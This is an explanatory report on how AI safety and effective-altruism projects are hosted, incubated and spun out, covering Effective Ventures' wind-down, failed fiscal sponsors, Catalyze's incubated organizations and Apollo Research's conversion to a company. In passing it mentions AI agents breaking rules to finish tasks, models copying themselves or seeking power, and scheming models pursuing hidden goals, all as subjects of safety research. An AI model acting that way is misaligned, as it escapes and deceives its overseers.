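Robinson saw real demand for sponsorship and wrote that there was still a role for sponsors that could host effective altruism projects. But he thought starting a new one was better than reforming EV, which had a damaged reputation and two parallel boards. He also thought a sponsor should decide how much risk it will accept and tell projects before they join, which EV had never done. His argument applies most strongly to a sponsor as varied as EV, which had grantmakers and a country house. A sponsor whose projects all do desk research on similar terms probably faces fewer potential claims and has less trouble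 agreeing on a policy.

The closure took longer than the one or two years EV originally expected. Longview left in February 2024, GovAI that November, and 80,000 Hours in March 2025. CEA and EA Funds chose to leave together as one organization, with a target date of 1 July 2025, according to calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025), in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. In its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) still expected the process to end in the coming year. That report was filed in February 2026, according to Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*. EV UK also had to dispose of a house, Wytham Abbey, which it wrote down by £8.6 million and sold for £6 million in November 2025.

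### Sponsors that lost their projects' money

EV's trouble came largely from a donor, and it stayed solvent long enough for its projects to leave in an orderly way. Projects at other sponsors have lost everything because the sponsor had already spent their money.

The International Humanities Center (IHC), a California sponsor, had more than 200 projects, mostly small activist groups, and charged them 10%. In December 2011 its director wrote to some of them that IHC was running a large deficit, and a month later he announced that it would close. One project leader said the director admitted that IHC had obligations of $1 million or more and $10,000 on hand. A list seen by Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) showed that IHC owed $890,000 to 45 of the groups, including $404,967 to the Afghan Women's Mission, which funded schools and a clinic for refugees. Project directors thought the full loss might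 be $1.5 million, but no one could be sure because most groups knew their balances only from IHC's statements.

Theft may explain some of it. Several people told Nonprofit Quarterly that a senior employee had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars of IHC's money in a fraudulent investment scheme, as either a participant or a victim. The allegation was unconfirmed, and IHC never reported it to the authorities. IHC's cash did fall from $598,387 to $103 during 2009. But its unrestricted funds were already $300,000 below zero at the start of 2008, which suggests that it had been spending project money on itself before then. A sponsor with sound accounts might have survived a theft of this size.

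Annual revenue at Philadelphia's Federation of Neighborhood Centers (FNC) grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and its bookkeeping did not keep up, though nobody has produced evidence of theft. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank*, FNC let projects draw checks on money they didn't have, and the balances it reported to them were out of date or wrong. The checks cleared because other projects had money in the same pool. FNC's chief executive also cited reimbursement grants, which pay out only after a project has spent the money, so someone has to cover the expense until then.

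In August 2025 FNC missed a payroll and froze outgoing payments, and at the end of the year it closed its sponsorship program. Ones Up, a youth employment group with a budget of roughly $800,000, shut down permanently. A cooking program for teenagers had ended its contract in January after receiving financial records that kept changing. It got all its money back in May.

A review by Social Impact Commons found that 24 groups had lost $426,081, while a campaign run by affected groups says that 62 organizations lost $719,812. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* reports that the lower figure covers FNC's active clients, so the campaign is presumably also counting groups that had closed or left. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations*, the head of Social Impact Commons says there is no record "of whose money was spent on whom."

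These cases call for different remedies. Requiring two people to approve each payment makes theft harder, but it would not have helped FNC, where staff approved payments without knowing whose money they were using. Good bookkeeping would have saved FNC's projects, but it could not have stopped FTX's creditors from pursuing EV.

### What limits the damage

A sponsor can hold each project's money in its own bank account, so that a project with an empty account can't make payments. A monthly report separating restricted from unrestricted money also costs very little. The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which sponsored more than 80 groups, failed to keep their money separate. Its leaders admitted to misspending at least $3.8 million of restricted funds on operating costs, according to KQED. Mission Local (2025) obtained minutes of an April 2025 board meeting that record a city official's complaint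 that the charity was not holding restricted funds in restricted accounts. Mission Local also reported that the charity's chief executive later told city supervisors he had seen no report separating restricted from unrestricted money until after June 2024.

Separate bank accounts for each project cost more than a shared one. A sponsor with 50 projects would have to check 600 monthly statements a year instead of 12. At an hour each and $50 an hour, that is $30,000 a year, or $600 per project. The sponsor also can't cover a late grant from a common pool, so it needs a reserve or a credit line. Because the accounts are still in the sponsor's name, someone with a valid claim against the sponsor may still be able to take money from them.

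**Runway rules.** Runway is the time a project can keep operating on the money it has. After FTX collapsed, EV set minimum runways and rules on when projects could spend. The essential rule is that a promised grant doesn't count toward runway until it arrives. Minimum runways leave some money unused. A project with $300,000 for the year that must keep three months' spending in reserve can use only $225,000 before it has to raise more or start to close. A small research team might hire one fewer person as a result.

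The sponsor needs a reserve too, and some ways of measuring it include money that is already committed. EV UK's policy was to hold at least six months of operating costs in net current assets, meaning cash and similar assets minus short-term debts. In June 2025 it had £11.7 million, about 12 months' worth, but its free reserves were only £62,563. Nearly all the rest was committed to particular purposes, so very little was available for an unexpected bill.

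**Audits.** Outside auditors check whether a charity's money exists and is classified correctly. IHC seems to have had no external audit until 2008, although its revenue had passed California's $2 million threshold for a compulsory one in 2006. When auditors examined the books, they reclassified a large amount of money as restricted, which made the deficit visible about three years before the collapse. IHC kept operating, and its projects kept sending it donations.

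An audit therefore helps only if somebody reads it and is prepared to leave the sponsor. Audits also arrive late. EV UK filed its 2024–25 accounts more than seven months after the financial year ended. An audit could easily cost a large sponsor five figures, but that cost, divided among dozens of projects, is small compared with what IHC's clients lost.

**Donor checks.** EV now investigates the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. This takes staff time, and a project may occasionally lose a donation as a result. Robinson doubted that these checks would have caught FTX, since the screening tool relies mainly on legal cases and reports of misconduct that are already public. Finding the fraud would probably have required expert auditors with access to FTX's books, which no charity could expect.

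**Separate subsidiaries.** The strongest protection against another project's liabilities is a separate legal entity for each project, such as the LLCs of Model L. If one subsidiary loses a lawsuit, the winner normally can't collect from the others. Each subsidiary needs its own registration, contracts, bank account and books, and the sponsor's staff must treat it as separate in practice. That is a lot of paperwork for a team of two with a one-year grant, but reasonable for a project that runs large events or holds several million dollars. Separate subsidiaries don't prevent poor accounting if the same overworked office keeps all the books.

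EV had a version of this protection in its two national charities, but it had left the relationship between them unclear. Clarifying it after December 2022 took a formal agreement, a chief executive for each charity and a lot of expensive legal advice, while the Charity Commission was already investigating. Both charities had taken FTX's money, so both still had to settle with its creditors.

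## How incubators start new AI safety organizations

A fiscal sponsor takes in a team that already has a plan, while an incubator sometimes starts before there is a team. Incubators differ mostly in how many early decisions they make themselves, from choosing the problem to raising the first large sum, and in what they want in return.

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit, brings would-be founders together and mostly lets them work on their own ideas, while the Future of Life Foundation picks the ideas itself. GovAI, the research group that left Effective Ventures in 2024, employs founders for a year while they work out what to start. Seldon Lab, founded in San Francisco in 2025, is an accelerator, a short, intensive program for young companies.

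### Choosing the idea and the founders

Staff at the Future of Life Foundation look for work that nobody is doing, then recruit someone to lead it. The Foundation aims to start three to five organizations a year. It also runs programs in areas it has chosen. In 2025, its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000–$50,000 for 12 weeks to people building AI tools that help humans reason and coordinate. Fellows were to present their work to potential funders, including the Foundation, which said it might help some fellows launch an organization.

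At its target rate, the Foundation would start 9 to 15 organizations in three years. It helped start the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), which was still operating through a fiscal sponsor in 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*. The Foundation's results are hard to judge against its target because it also supports pilot projects that may never need an organization, and because a launch can mean anything from a sponsored team to a registered charity.

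Catalyze Impact described its first plan as similar to the program of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that works mainly in global health and animal welfare. But Charity Entrepreneurship researches ideas before it recruits people to carry them out, whereas Catalyze expected researchers to arrive with their own proposals. Under Catalyze's funding proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, staff would shortlist applications and a panel of outside experts would judge each idea's route to impact and potential to grow.

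GovAI is somewhere between incubators that start with an idea and those that start with a person. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) suggests several organizations that a resident might start, including one that would place security engineers in hospitals and water systems and another that would write provisional safety standards for AI companies to adopt voluntarily. Residents can also propose something else, start a project inside an existing organization, or decide after some months not to launch anything. Halcyon Futures starts with the person. *Founder Toolkit* describes it as finding leaders in business, policy and academia and helping them take on ambitious projects.

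An incubator that picks the idea can direct people to neglected work, but it then has to find a founder who cares enough about somebody else's idea to spend years on it. A founder who brings their own idea is already committed to it but may be slow to drop it when it isn't working.

Finding a co-founder is difficult for researchers because they tend to know other researchers. Catalyze planned to recruit up to 20 people, split between researchers and experienced organizers, and have them do assignments together online before meeting in London. It hoped that at least three in five would find a co-founder through the program and still be working with that person four months after it ended.

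### Money, training and legal form

Catalyze's original budget was $635,000 for 20 participants, or about $32,000 each. That covered three months of stipends, two months of housing in London, an office and the incubator's staff. By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised only about $130,000, and it planned a cheaper version. *AI Safety Incubation Program*, the call for applications, describes an in-person phase in January and a stipend that founders had to request.

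GovAI spends far more per founder. A resident in Washington typically earns $80,000–$180,000 and gets about $150,000 in seed funding through GovAI's partner funders, for a total of $230,000–$330,000 before staff time. This makes the role possible for someone with a mortgage, but the same money supports far fewer founders.

Incubators differ less in the training they offer. Catalyze planned workshops on hiring, fundraising and managing research, followed by regular sessions with mentors. GovAI offers meetings with its senior staff and feedback from its researchers. Introductions probably provide much of the value, because new founders rarely know which funders to approach or whose opinion those funders will ask for.

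Incubators also influence the legal form new organizations take. Catalyze let founders choose. GovAI offers to help nonprofit founders find a fiscal sponsor and says it is working on similarly concrete support for companies. Seldon Lab required a for-profit structure for its January to April 2026 batch. Luthien, which Catalyze incubated, gave that requirement as one of its reasons for changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation.

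Catalyze has one network of donors and another of investors for the first fundraising round. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, each donor round features three to six proposals, mostly from organizations Catalyze has incubated, and $50,000–$300,000 can be enough to launch an organization. The donors decide for themselves or defer to independent experts, but Catalyze has a lot of say over which proposals they see.

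| | Catalyze Impact | Future of Life Foundation | GovAI | Seldon Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Founders, with expert screening | Staff | Founder, with suggestions from staff | Founders |
| Founders | Matched during the program | Recruited for the idea | Hired individually | Apply as a company |
| Support | Stipend on request, mentors, donor network | $25,000–$50,000 stipend in the 2025 fellowship | Year's salary, about $150,000 in seed funding | 12-week program |
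| Legal form | Any | Varies | Any | For-profit only |

GovAI says it takes no equity or other stake in the organizations it incubates. Catalyze's proposal did not ask founders for a fee or shares. Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab* describes a mix of research publication and startup investment, so Seldon presumably gains financially if its companies do well.

A nonprofit incubator still gets influence and a track record to show its donors. Ryan Kidd, who gave Catalyze $15,000 in its early days, was unusually open about this. Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and co-directed MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers whose alumni were likely to apply to Catalyze's program. Funders might judge MATS partly by what those alumni achieved. Kidd had also co-founded the London office where Catalyze wanted to hold its program. None of this paid Kidd anything, but each new organization could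 make several existing ones look more successful.

### What happened to Catalyze's eleven organizations

The pilot ran in the winter of 2024–25. In its launch announcement, Catalyze introduced eleven organizations, eight of which were nonprofits or expected to be. Seven listed a single founder, which is surprising for a program built around matching co-founders.

| Organization | Work | Form planned at launch | Money sought | Later record |
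|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards on AI agents | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 | Finished its first funded project and planned more |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 | Became Coordinal Research, a company; wound down in 2026 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed startup | Automating safety research | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 | Merged into Coordinal |
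| Luthien | Software for controlling untrusted AI | Nonprofit | $500,000 | Raised nearly $190,000 at first; founder has moved on |
| Netholabs | Emulating brains | Company | Not stated | Now aims to build general intelligence |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company staff | Nonprofit | $264,000 | A founder went on to a communications project |
| TamperSec | Tamper detection for AI hardware | Company | Up to $2 million | Advertised three jobs; later status unclear |
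| More Light | Protecting AI company insiders who speak up | Nonprofit | About $700,000 | Unclear |
| Live Theory | New research methods | Nonprofit | $100,000–$500,000 | Unclear |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents over days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–$200,000 | Unclear |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms inspired by biology | Nonprofit | 475,000 (currency not stated) | Unclear |

Before the pilot, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to each raise more than $1 million within a year, which meant four of the eleven. The three it later highlighted had raised much less at that point: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal and $15,000 for Wiser Human. By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, and *The Program*, a copy of Catalyze's website saved by Longterm Wiki, says that most had raised "6 or 7 figures". That range runs from $100,000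 to almost $10 million, so it doesn't show whether the pilot reached its goal, but I think the early sums suggest it fell short.

Wiser Human spent its whole small grant on computing. It ran 60,000 tests of ways to stop AI agents from breaking rules to finish a task, published a paper and its code, and said it would continue this work. Luthien released a free tool that monitors and restricts AI models, but its founder, Dhyani, has since started another organization, Separatrix, and writes about Luthien in the past tense.

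Netholabs is the most awkward case for a safety incubator. At launch it wanted to emulate brains to preserve "human agency". An undated later version of its home page calls it "a neolab building general intelligence at biological efficiency". The research, which records brain activity in animals and trains models on it, looks much the same, and the new wording may be aimed at investors. Catalyze had acknowledged the risk that it might accidentally incubate organizations that speed up AI capabilities, but rated this unlikely. It proposed to help founders write protective charters and vet investors, safeguards that matter most for a company whose research could make AI more capable.

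### How Coordinal closed

Ronak Mehta's 2026 account of Coordinal Research describes in unusual detail what happens after incubation. Mehta wanted to build a system that could carry out AI safety experiments from a written request. The first co-founder match at Catalyze ended in late January 2025, and Mehta then joined Thibodeau, another participant.

They spent much of the next six months on grant applications, none of which succeeded, and lived on savings. A funder who had turned them down at Catalyze's pitch event changed their mind in April, and the company eventually raised $125,000. Mehta had grown tired of slow grant decisions and created a Delaware company in a day. The money came through a SAFE, a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. Some of it had begun as donations on Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Mehta told those donors that any proceeds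 from a sale would return to their Manifund balances.

More than half of the $125,000 went to computing and contractors, and Mehta estimated that the rest could not pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Thibodeau left in October 2025. A new co-founder joined in November and left in January. Mehta then spent about $30,000 on computing in a month and nearly tripled the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. In April 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

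Mehta's most useful criticism is that a seed grant well below the cost of the work may do harm, because it keeps founders trying without giving them enough to succeed. This is a single case, and Mehta also admits to building too much and showing it to people too late. But $125,000 clearly wasn't enough for a project with heavy computing costs, even though it is well within the range that Catalyze considers enough for a launch.

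### Whether incubation works

Mehta had earlier told Catalyze that Coordinal would not have existed without the program. That is good evidence that Catalyze caused Coordinal to start, but Coordinal's closure shows why starting an organization is a poor measure of success.

Catalyze reports encouraging results from its participants, who estimated that the program had sped up their work by about 11 months on average. By the end, 85% rated their time there as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings may be biased, because the participants had just spent months on the program and still needed its introductions. They also could not easily know how long it would have taken them to found an organization alone.

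Selection bias is a bigger problem. According to Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring*, the pilot had more than 200 applicants. Suppose an incubator admits the best 20 of 200 applicants, and half of those 20 would have started an organization anyway, compared with a tenth of the other 180. Even if the program has no effect, its participants will be five times as likely as the rejected applicants to become founders. Better selection therefore makes an incubator's results look more impressive, whether or not the program helps its participants.

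Several programs can also take credit for the same organization. TamperSec's founder was working on it full-time before the pilot began and had support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an Entrepreneur First program. Luthien went through both Catalyze and Seldon Lab. If each program takes full credit, the combined totals will overstate what incubation has achieved.

Charity Entrepreneurship has a longer record. It estimates that about 40% of its charities match the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields, another 40% do steadier but less exceptional work, and 20% have closed or may close. It deserves credit for publishing a failure rate, but its estimates have no comparison group. It also works mostly in fields where a charity can estimate its cost per life saved or per animal helped, and AI safety has no equivalent measure.

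Economists have better evidence on companies. Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee's *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018) compares startups whose applications to Start-Up Chile scored just above a cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the help they received. Cash and office space had no detectable effect on their own, but adding training in entrepreneurship improved the startups' performance.

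Money did matter in Nigeria, where a business plan competition chose some of its winners by lottery. David McKenzie's *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017) found that grants averaging about $50,000 raised a firm's chance of having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. The two results may differ because Nigerian entrepreneurs had fewer other sources of capital. Both studies measure commercial growth, which could be a bad sign for an AI safety group if it comes from dropping the safety work.

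An AI safety incubator could run a similar test cheaply. It could admit the clearly strongest applicants, choose among the borderline ones by lottery, and follow the lottery's winners and losers for three years. With 20 places a year, one program's results would be imprecise, but several programs could pool their data.

### New organizations or larger ones

The argument for more organizations became prominent in 2023, when many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but few could find jobs. Catalyze argued that existing groups were not growing fast enough to hire them, often because growth is hard and doesn't suit every group. The alternative was independent research on short grants, which is a poor option for anyone supporting a family. Kidd added that new organizations could try neglected research ideas. The failure of a new group also seemed to do little harm, since its staff could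 take what they had learned to another one.

The argument for incubating new organizations is strongest if a lack of positions is holding the field back. If the field instead lacks people who can manage researchers, a new organization may only move a good manager out of an existing one. And if money is short, new groups compete for the same grants while each pays for its own accounting, board and fundraising.

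Enlarging an existing organization avoids many of the difficulties of starting a new one, because it already has managers and a payroll, and funders can look at its past work. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, enough for 100 seed grants of $300,000, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But an established group is likely to hire people who fit its current research, and a mistake by its leaders affects a larger share of the field's money.

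After Coordinal, Mehta was pessimistic about starting organizations. Large AI companies kept releasing tools that did what Coordinal was building, investors mostly wanted security products, and nonprofit founders effectively had one big funder to convince. In July 2026, however, GovAI wrote that more funding was available for ambitious projects than ever before. Mehta had just been refused money and GovAI was recruiting founders, which may explain their different views. Both could be right if funders have plenty of money but prefer people with a strong research record.

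Some new organizations now start with a large, experienced staff. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to study how to align very advanced AI, brought together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. Incubators are still useful for founders without that experience, and for work that no existing group wants to take on. Talos Network is piloting an incubator for AI policy organizations in Europe, where it thinks there are few. In a city with several established groups, a founder might do better to ask one of them to host the project first.

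## How a project leaves its host, as a charity or as a company

When a project outgrows its host, or its founders want control of its money, they have to move everything it uses, from its bank balance to its name, into a new legal entity. Under Model A, the host owns nearly all of this, so the founders have to negotiate the transfer even when both sides want the split.

### The steps and who can block them

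| Step | Who can block it | What tends to take time |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to leave | The host's board | Agreeing on timing and unpaid bills |
| Forming a new entity | Almost nobody | Choosing a country and a legal form |
| Choosing the first board | The host, if its consent depends on the choice | Finding qualified people without conflicts |
| Getting charitable status | The IRS or the Charity Commission | Waiting, and answering questions about purposes |
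| Moving money already received | The host's board | Waiting for charitable status |
| Moving grants not yet paid | The funder | New grant agreements |
| Moving staff | Each employee, and immigration authorities for some | Payroll, pensions and visas |
| Moving contracts and data | The other party to each contract | Asking for consent, one contract at a time |
| Moving the name and intellectual property | The host's board | Establishing who owns what |

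One reluctant member of the host's board may be enough to slow a departure. At EV UK, the board usually defers a resolution for further discussion when a trustee opposes it, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). A large funder also has an informal veto, because a project that depends on it would be foolish to leave without knowing that the funder would keep funding it. When 80,000 Hours announced that it was leaving, Open Philanthropy was providing 80% of its general budget.

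Founders can form a company or a nonprofit corporation within days, without asking the host, but the host usually transfers the money only once the new organization has charitable status, which takes far longer to get. Giving What We Can registered a US charity first, then began registering in the UK and Canada. After that, it planned to move its brand, databases, website, contracts and donation platform, and it expected most of this to take 12 months.

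The host normally grants the project's balance to the new charity, with the donors' restrictions still in force. In the year to June 2025, EV UK paid £4,908,020 to Giving What We Can's new UK charity and £305,889 to Non-Trivial, a teenage fellowship programme that left in April 2025. Grants that a funder has promised but not yet paid are harder to move. The funder's agreement is with the host, so the funder has to sign a new one and may reconsider the grant.

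In the UK, employees usually move automatically with their work and keep their terms under the TUPE regulations. In the US, the host ends the job and the new organization offers another, so benefits depend on the new offer. In both countries, people on work visas need a new employer that can sponsor them. For a team that tests AI models, the contracts may be the most delicate part, because an AI company that gave the host access to an unreleased model has to agree to give the new organization access too.

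The host keeps responsibility for most of what happened before the split, along with old records and some fixed costs, so the last projects to leave can end up paying a larger share of the host's costs. As projects left EV UK, its support costs fell from £6.2 million to £4.4 million in a year, but its projects' direct costs fell faster, from £17.3 million to £11.1 million. Support costs therefore rose from 36% to 40% of direct costs.

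The choice of the first board matters more than any of these transfers, because a good board can renegotiate a bad contract later, but usually only the board can replace bad directors. Sitting directors usually choose their successors, so a host that picks three of the first five could shape the majority for decades without a formal right to a seat, provided those three vote together whenever a seat falls vacant. The first board also approves the transfer agreement, sets the chief executive's pay and writes the conflict-of-interest rules.

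A founder who chooses the board alone may recruit friends who never supervise anything. A host that has watched the founder work for years is well placed to notice this. But the host has its own interests in the negotiation, so it is probably safest to have someone outside both organizations help find board members.

### How 80,000 Hours became two organizations

80,000 Hours, the career-advice group, took almost two years to leave Effective Ventures (EV). It had considered leaving several times before it studied the question properly in May 2023. It announced its decision to leave that December, the same month that *EV updates* set out EV's plan to release every project after the FTX settlement. 80,000 Hours still needed a permanent chief executive, a board and more administrative staff then. Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024.

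Getting charitable status then took much of the time. The Charity Commission's *Governing document 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* dates the new charity's incorporation to 13 June 2024, and the Commission's *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* dates its registration to 7 March 2025, almost nine months later. Companies House had registered a change to the charity's articles only three days before registration, which suggests the wording was one of the last things settled. The spinout was complete on 31 March, 24 days after registration.

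This was fairly quick by EV's standards. CEA had also planned to leave in 2025 but was still part of EV when it published *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

80,000 Hours now consists of two UK entities. 80,000 Hours Limited runs the website, podcast, job board and one-on-one advice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Terms of use*, it is a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee but not a registered charity. The 80,000 Hours Foundation is a charity that receives donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours' completion notice lists five directors for the company and three trustees for the charity, with one person on both boards.

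A staff member explained why 80,000 Hours has both a charity and a non-charitable entity in a reply to a reader of its program review for 2023 to mid-2025. Some of its work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what the Charity Commission regards as clearly charitable. A single charity would have had to restrict that work, and donors to a non-charity would have lost their tax relief. With two entities, the charity can receive donations and fund only the clearly charitable work. The drawback is that 80,000 Hours has two boards and two sets of accounts.

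The second entity matters because the charity's registered purposes are limited to career help for people up to 25, public education about working in the nonprofit sector, and research into poverty. None mentions AI, although 80,000 Hours has made advanced AI its main focus. They probably don't cover advising a 35-year-old engineer about joining an AI company.

Keeping the name and the content in the charity also gives donors some protection. If the company's directors wanted to turn the service into a business, they would need the charity's trustees to sell or license the brand, and the trustees would have a duty to get a proper price.

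### GovAI, METR and Epoch

GovAI grew out of a research group at Yale and then spent several years in Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It left the university around the end of 2021. In its relaunch announcement, GovAI said its new nonprofit structure gave it more flexibility. It planned a conference and student prizes, and was considering making grants. It also thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism, as EV was then called, for "temporary fiscal sponsorship". The sponsorship lasted nearly three years, until 15 November 2024. During that time GovAI had a five-member advisory board, but EV's trustees had legal authority over GovAI.

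The Oxford institute has since closed. GovAI could hardly have planned for that, but if its staff had stayed, they would have needed a new host at short notice. Leaving in two stages let the team escape university administration before it had to build its own.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began as ARC Evals, a team inside a research charity called the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's other team did theoretical work on alignment. In mid-2023 Apollo Research described ARC Evals as testing a wide range of capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself or seek power. Unlike theory, which a few researchers can do, this work needs engineers, computing power and agreements with AI companies. The team became independent in December 2023. It took a new name and ARC kept its own, which avoided the confusion that EV had when a project shared its name.

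Epoch, which studies trends in AI, spun out of Rethink Priorities, a full-service sponsor that lists it as a previously sponsored project. Rethink Priorities' own team had recruited 42 of the 114 people who had joined its sponsored projects by the end of 2025. A project that leaves such a sponsor loses the sponsor's recruiters just when it has to hire people to run payroll, benefits and compliance. It should probably hire an operations manager some months before it leaves, and pay for both the manager and the sponsor during the overlap.

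### Selling charitable work to a company

A charity can give its assets to another charity but not to a company's private owners. Donors received tax relief because their money would serve the public, so a founder who wants to carry on the work in a company has to buy the assets at fair market value, the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were forced to make the deal. British trustees' duty to act solely in the charity's interests has much the same effect.

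US federal tax law penalizes insiders who underpay for a charity's property. Suppose a charity's software is worth $2 million and a company owned by the charity's director buys it for $500,000. The $1.5 million difference is an "excess benefit", which the director must repay, along with a 25% tax of $375,000. If the director doesn't repay in time, a further tax of 200% applies. The leader of a small project inside a large sponsor may not count as an insider under this rule, but the sponsor still can't sell its property below its value for private gain.

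The fair price of AI safety research is hard to work out because little of it has ever been for sale. Suppose a set of tests for AI models took four person-years to build, at $200,000 a year. Valued at cost, the tests are worth $800,000. An appraiser might instead estimate a 20% chance that a product based on them would earn $2 million a year for five years, which gives a value of about $1.3 million at a 15% discount rate. If the chance is 40%, the value doubles. The founders know the most about that chance, but they have reason to give the appraiser a lower estimate than they give investors.

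The valuation also leaves out much of what donors paid for. Staff can change employers without any payment to the charity, and an AI company that trusts a particular team will probably keep trusting it after they move. A fair price for the code and data may therefore be well below the value of the organization that donations built.

### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model pursues its own goals while appearing to do what its developers want. It started in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, and Rethink Priorities was its sponsor. Apollo planned to leave after 6 to 12 months but stayed for more than two and a half years.

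Apollo's founders said at the start that they might form a public benefit corporation (PBC) if philanthropic money was short and they found a product that both made money and improved safety. They said they were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives of this path" and that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything.

Donors covered some of Apollo Research's costs. Manifund lists $310,249 in early donations, nearly all from two gifts of $200,000 and $100,000. By December 2024 Apollo was working with the UK and US governments and several AI companies, but it was still looking for funders who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term (Apollo Research, 2024). Its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

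On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). It gave three reasons. Demand for its research and testing was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It said safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, so the response had to be much larger. It also expected AI safety to become a big market, which it wanted to help shape.

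The demand argument is weaker than it looks, because a charity can charge for its services. Apollo Research had already done so as a nonprofit, when the UK AI Safety Institute contracted it to develop tests for deception. But a charity cannot sell shares, and without investors it is hard to pay a software team for years before the product earns anything. The forum essay *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* adds that running a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year, or about 150 people, seems extremely difficult. Universities and hospitals are much larger, but they have tuition, insurance payments and endowments. The limit probably does apply to a research group that depends on a few donors.

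To carry out the move, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. This is the right procedure, but the announcement doesn't give the price, the valuer's name or a list of what Apollo bought, so outsiders can't check the valuation. It also describes the valuation only from the buyer's side. The nonprofit had the legal duty to get a fair price, so it would be reassuring to know that its board had commissioned or reviewed the valuation.

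OpenAI's nonprofit received a 26% share of the new company in OpenAI's restructuring, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. Apollo's announcement mentions no shares for its nonprofit. A charity with shares gains if the company grows, whereas one with cash can spend it immediately and loses nothing if the company fails. Cash seems a reasonable choice for people who think the next few years matter most, though any later gains then go to the investors and staff.

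Apollo also raised a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said the investors understood its mission and that more people wanted to invest than it had room for. It planned to keep research separate from the new product team, and expected philanthropy to keep funding some of its research and governance work.

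Apollo had not decided the future of the nonprofit. It said the remaining money would serve the nonprofit's mission, for example by building up the field of AI evaluations or supporting research on scheming. The company works on the same subjects. If the nonprofit's money paid for the company's own research, the people approving those grants would need to be independent of the company for the sale to have achieved much.

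Apollo said it had told foundations all along that it might become a company. Its 2023 launch post supports this, at least for donors who read it. The post gave them less warning about the product, because it suggested selling audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tools for examining models' internal workings, while Apollo's first product monitors AI coding agents.

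### Mission seats and founder control

The legal form gives the public purpose limited protection. No Delaware public benefit corporation has ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. Apollo therefore added "mission seats" to its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

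Apollo assigned the third and sixth seats to mission directors. On a three-person board, Kokotajlo is the only mission director and has a third of the votes. The mission directors' share falls to a fifth if the board grows to five, and returns to a third when the sixth seat is filled. The other directors can outvote them at every size. In its announcement, Apollo gives mission directors no veto and doesn't explain who appoints or removes them. Their influence would come mainly from seeing the company's plans, objecting early and, if necessary, resigning in public. A well-known critic of AI companies has some leverage, because resigning can do the company some damage.

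Luthien, the software group incubated by Catalyze, made a similar change on a smaller scale. Besides meeting its accelerator's requirement, it wanted to move faster than grant cycles allowed, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. It formed a Delaware public benefit corporation, contacted everyone who had funded the nonprofit, and dealt with each grant individually.

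Luthien said it had no intellectual property to transfer because the founders had assigned their work directly to the company. That raises no problem if the founders owned the work, but if they wrote the code as the nonprofit's employees, the company would normally have to pay for it. Luthien didn't say which was the case in its short explanation, though the amount at stake was probably small for such a young group.

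Luthien's charter also provides for a director chosen by an outside "Mission Guardian Entity", but the founders postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. In the meantime, their shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. Luthien presented this as protection for the mission, and it does help protect against impatient investors. But it relies on the founders staying and not changing their minds, and one of the two, Dhyani, has already moved to another organization.

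### Apollo's work as a company

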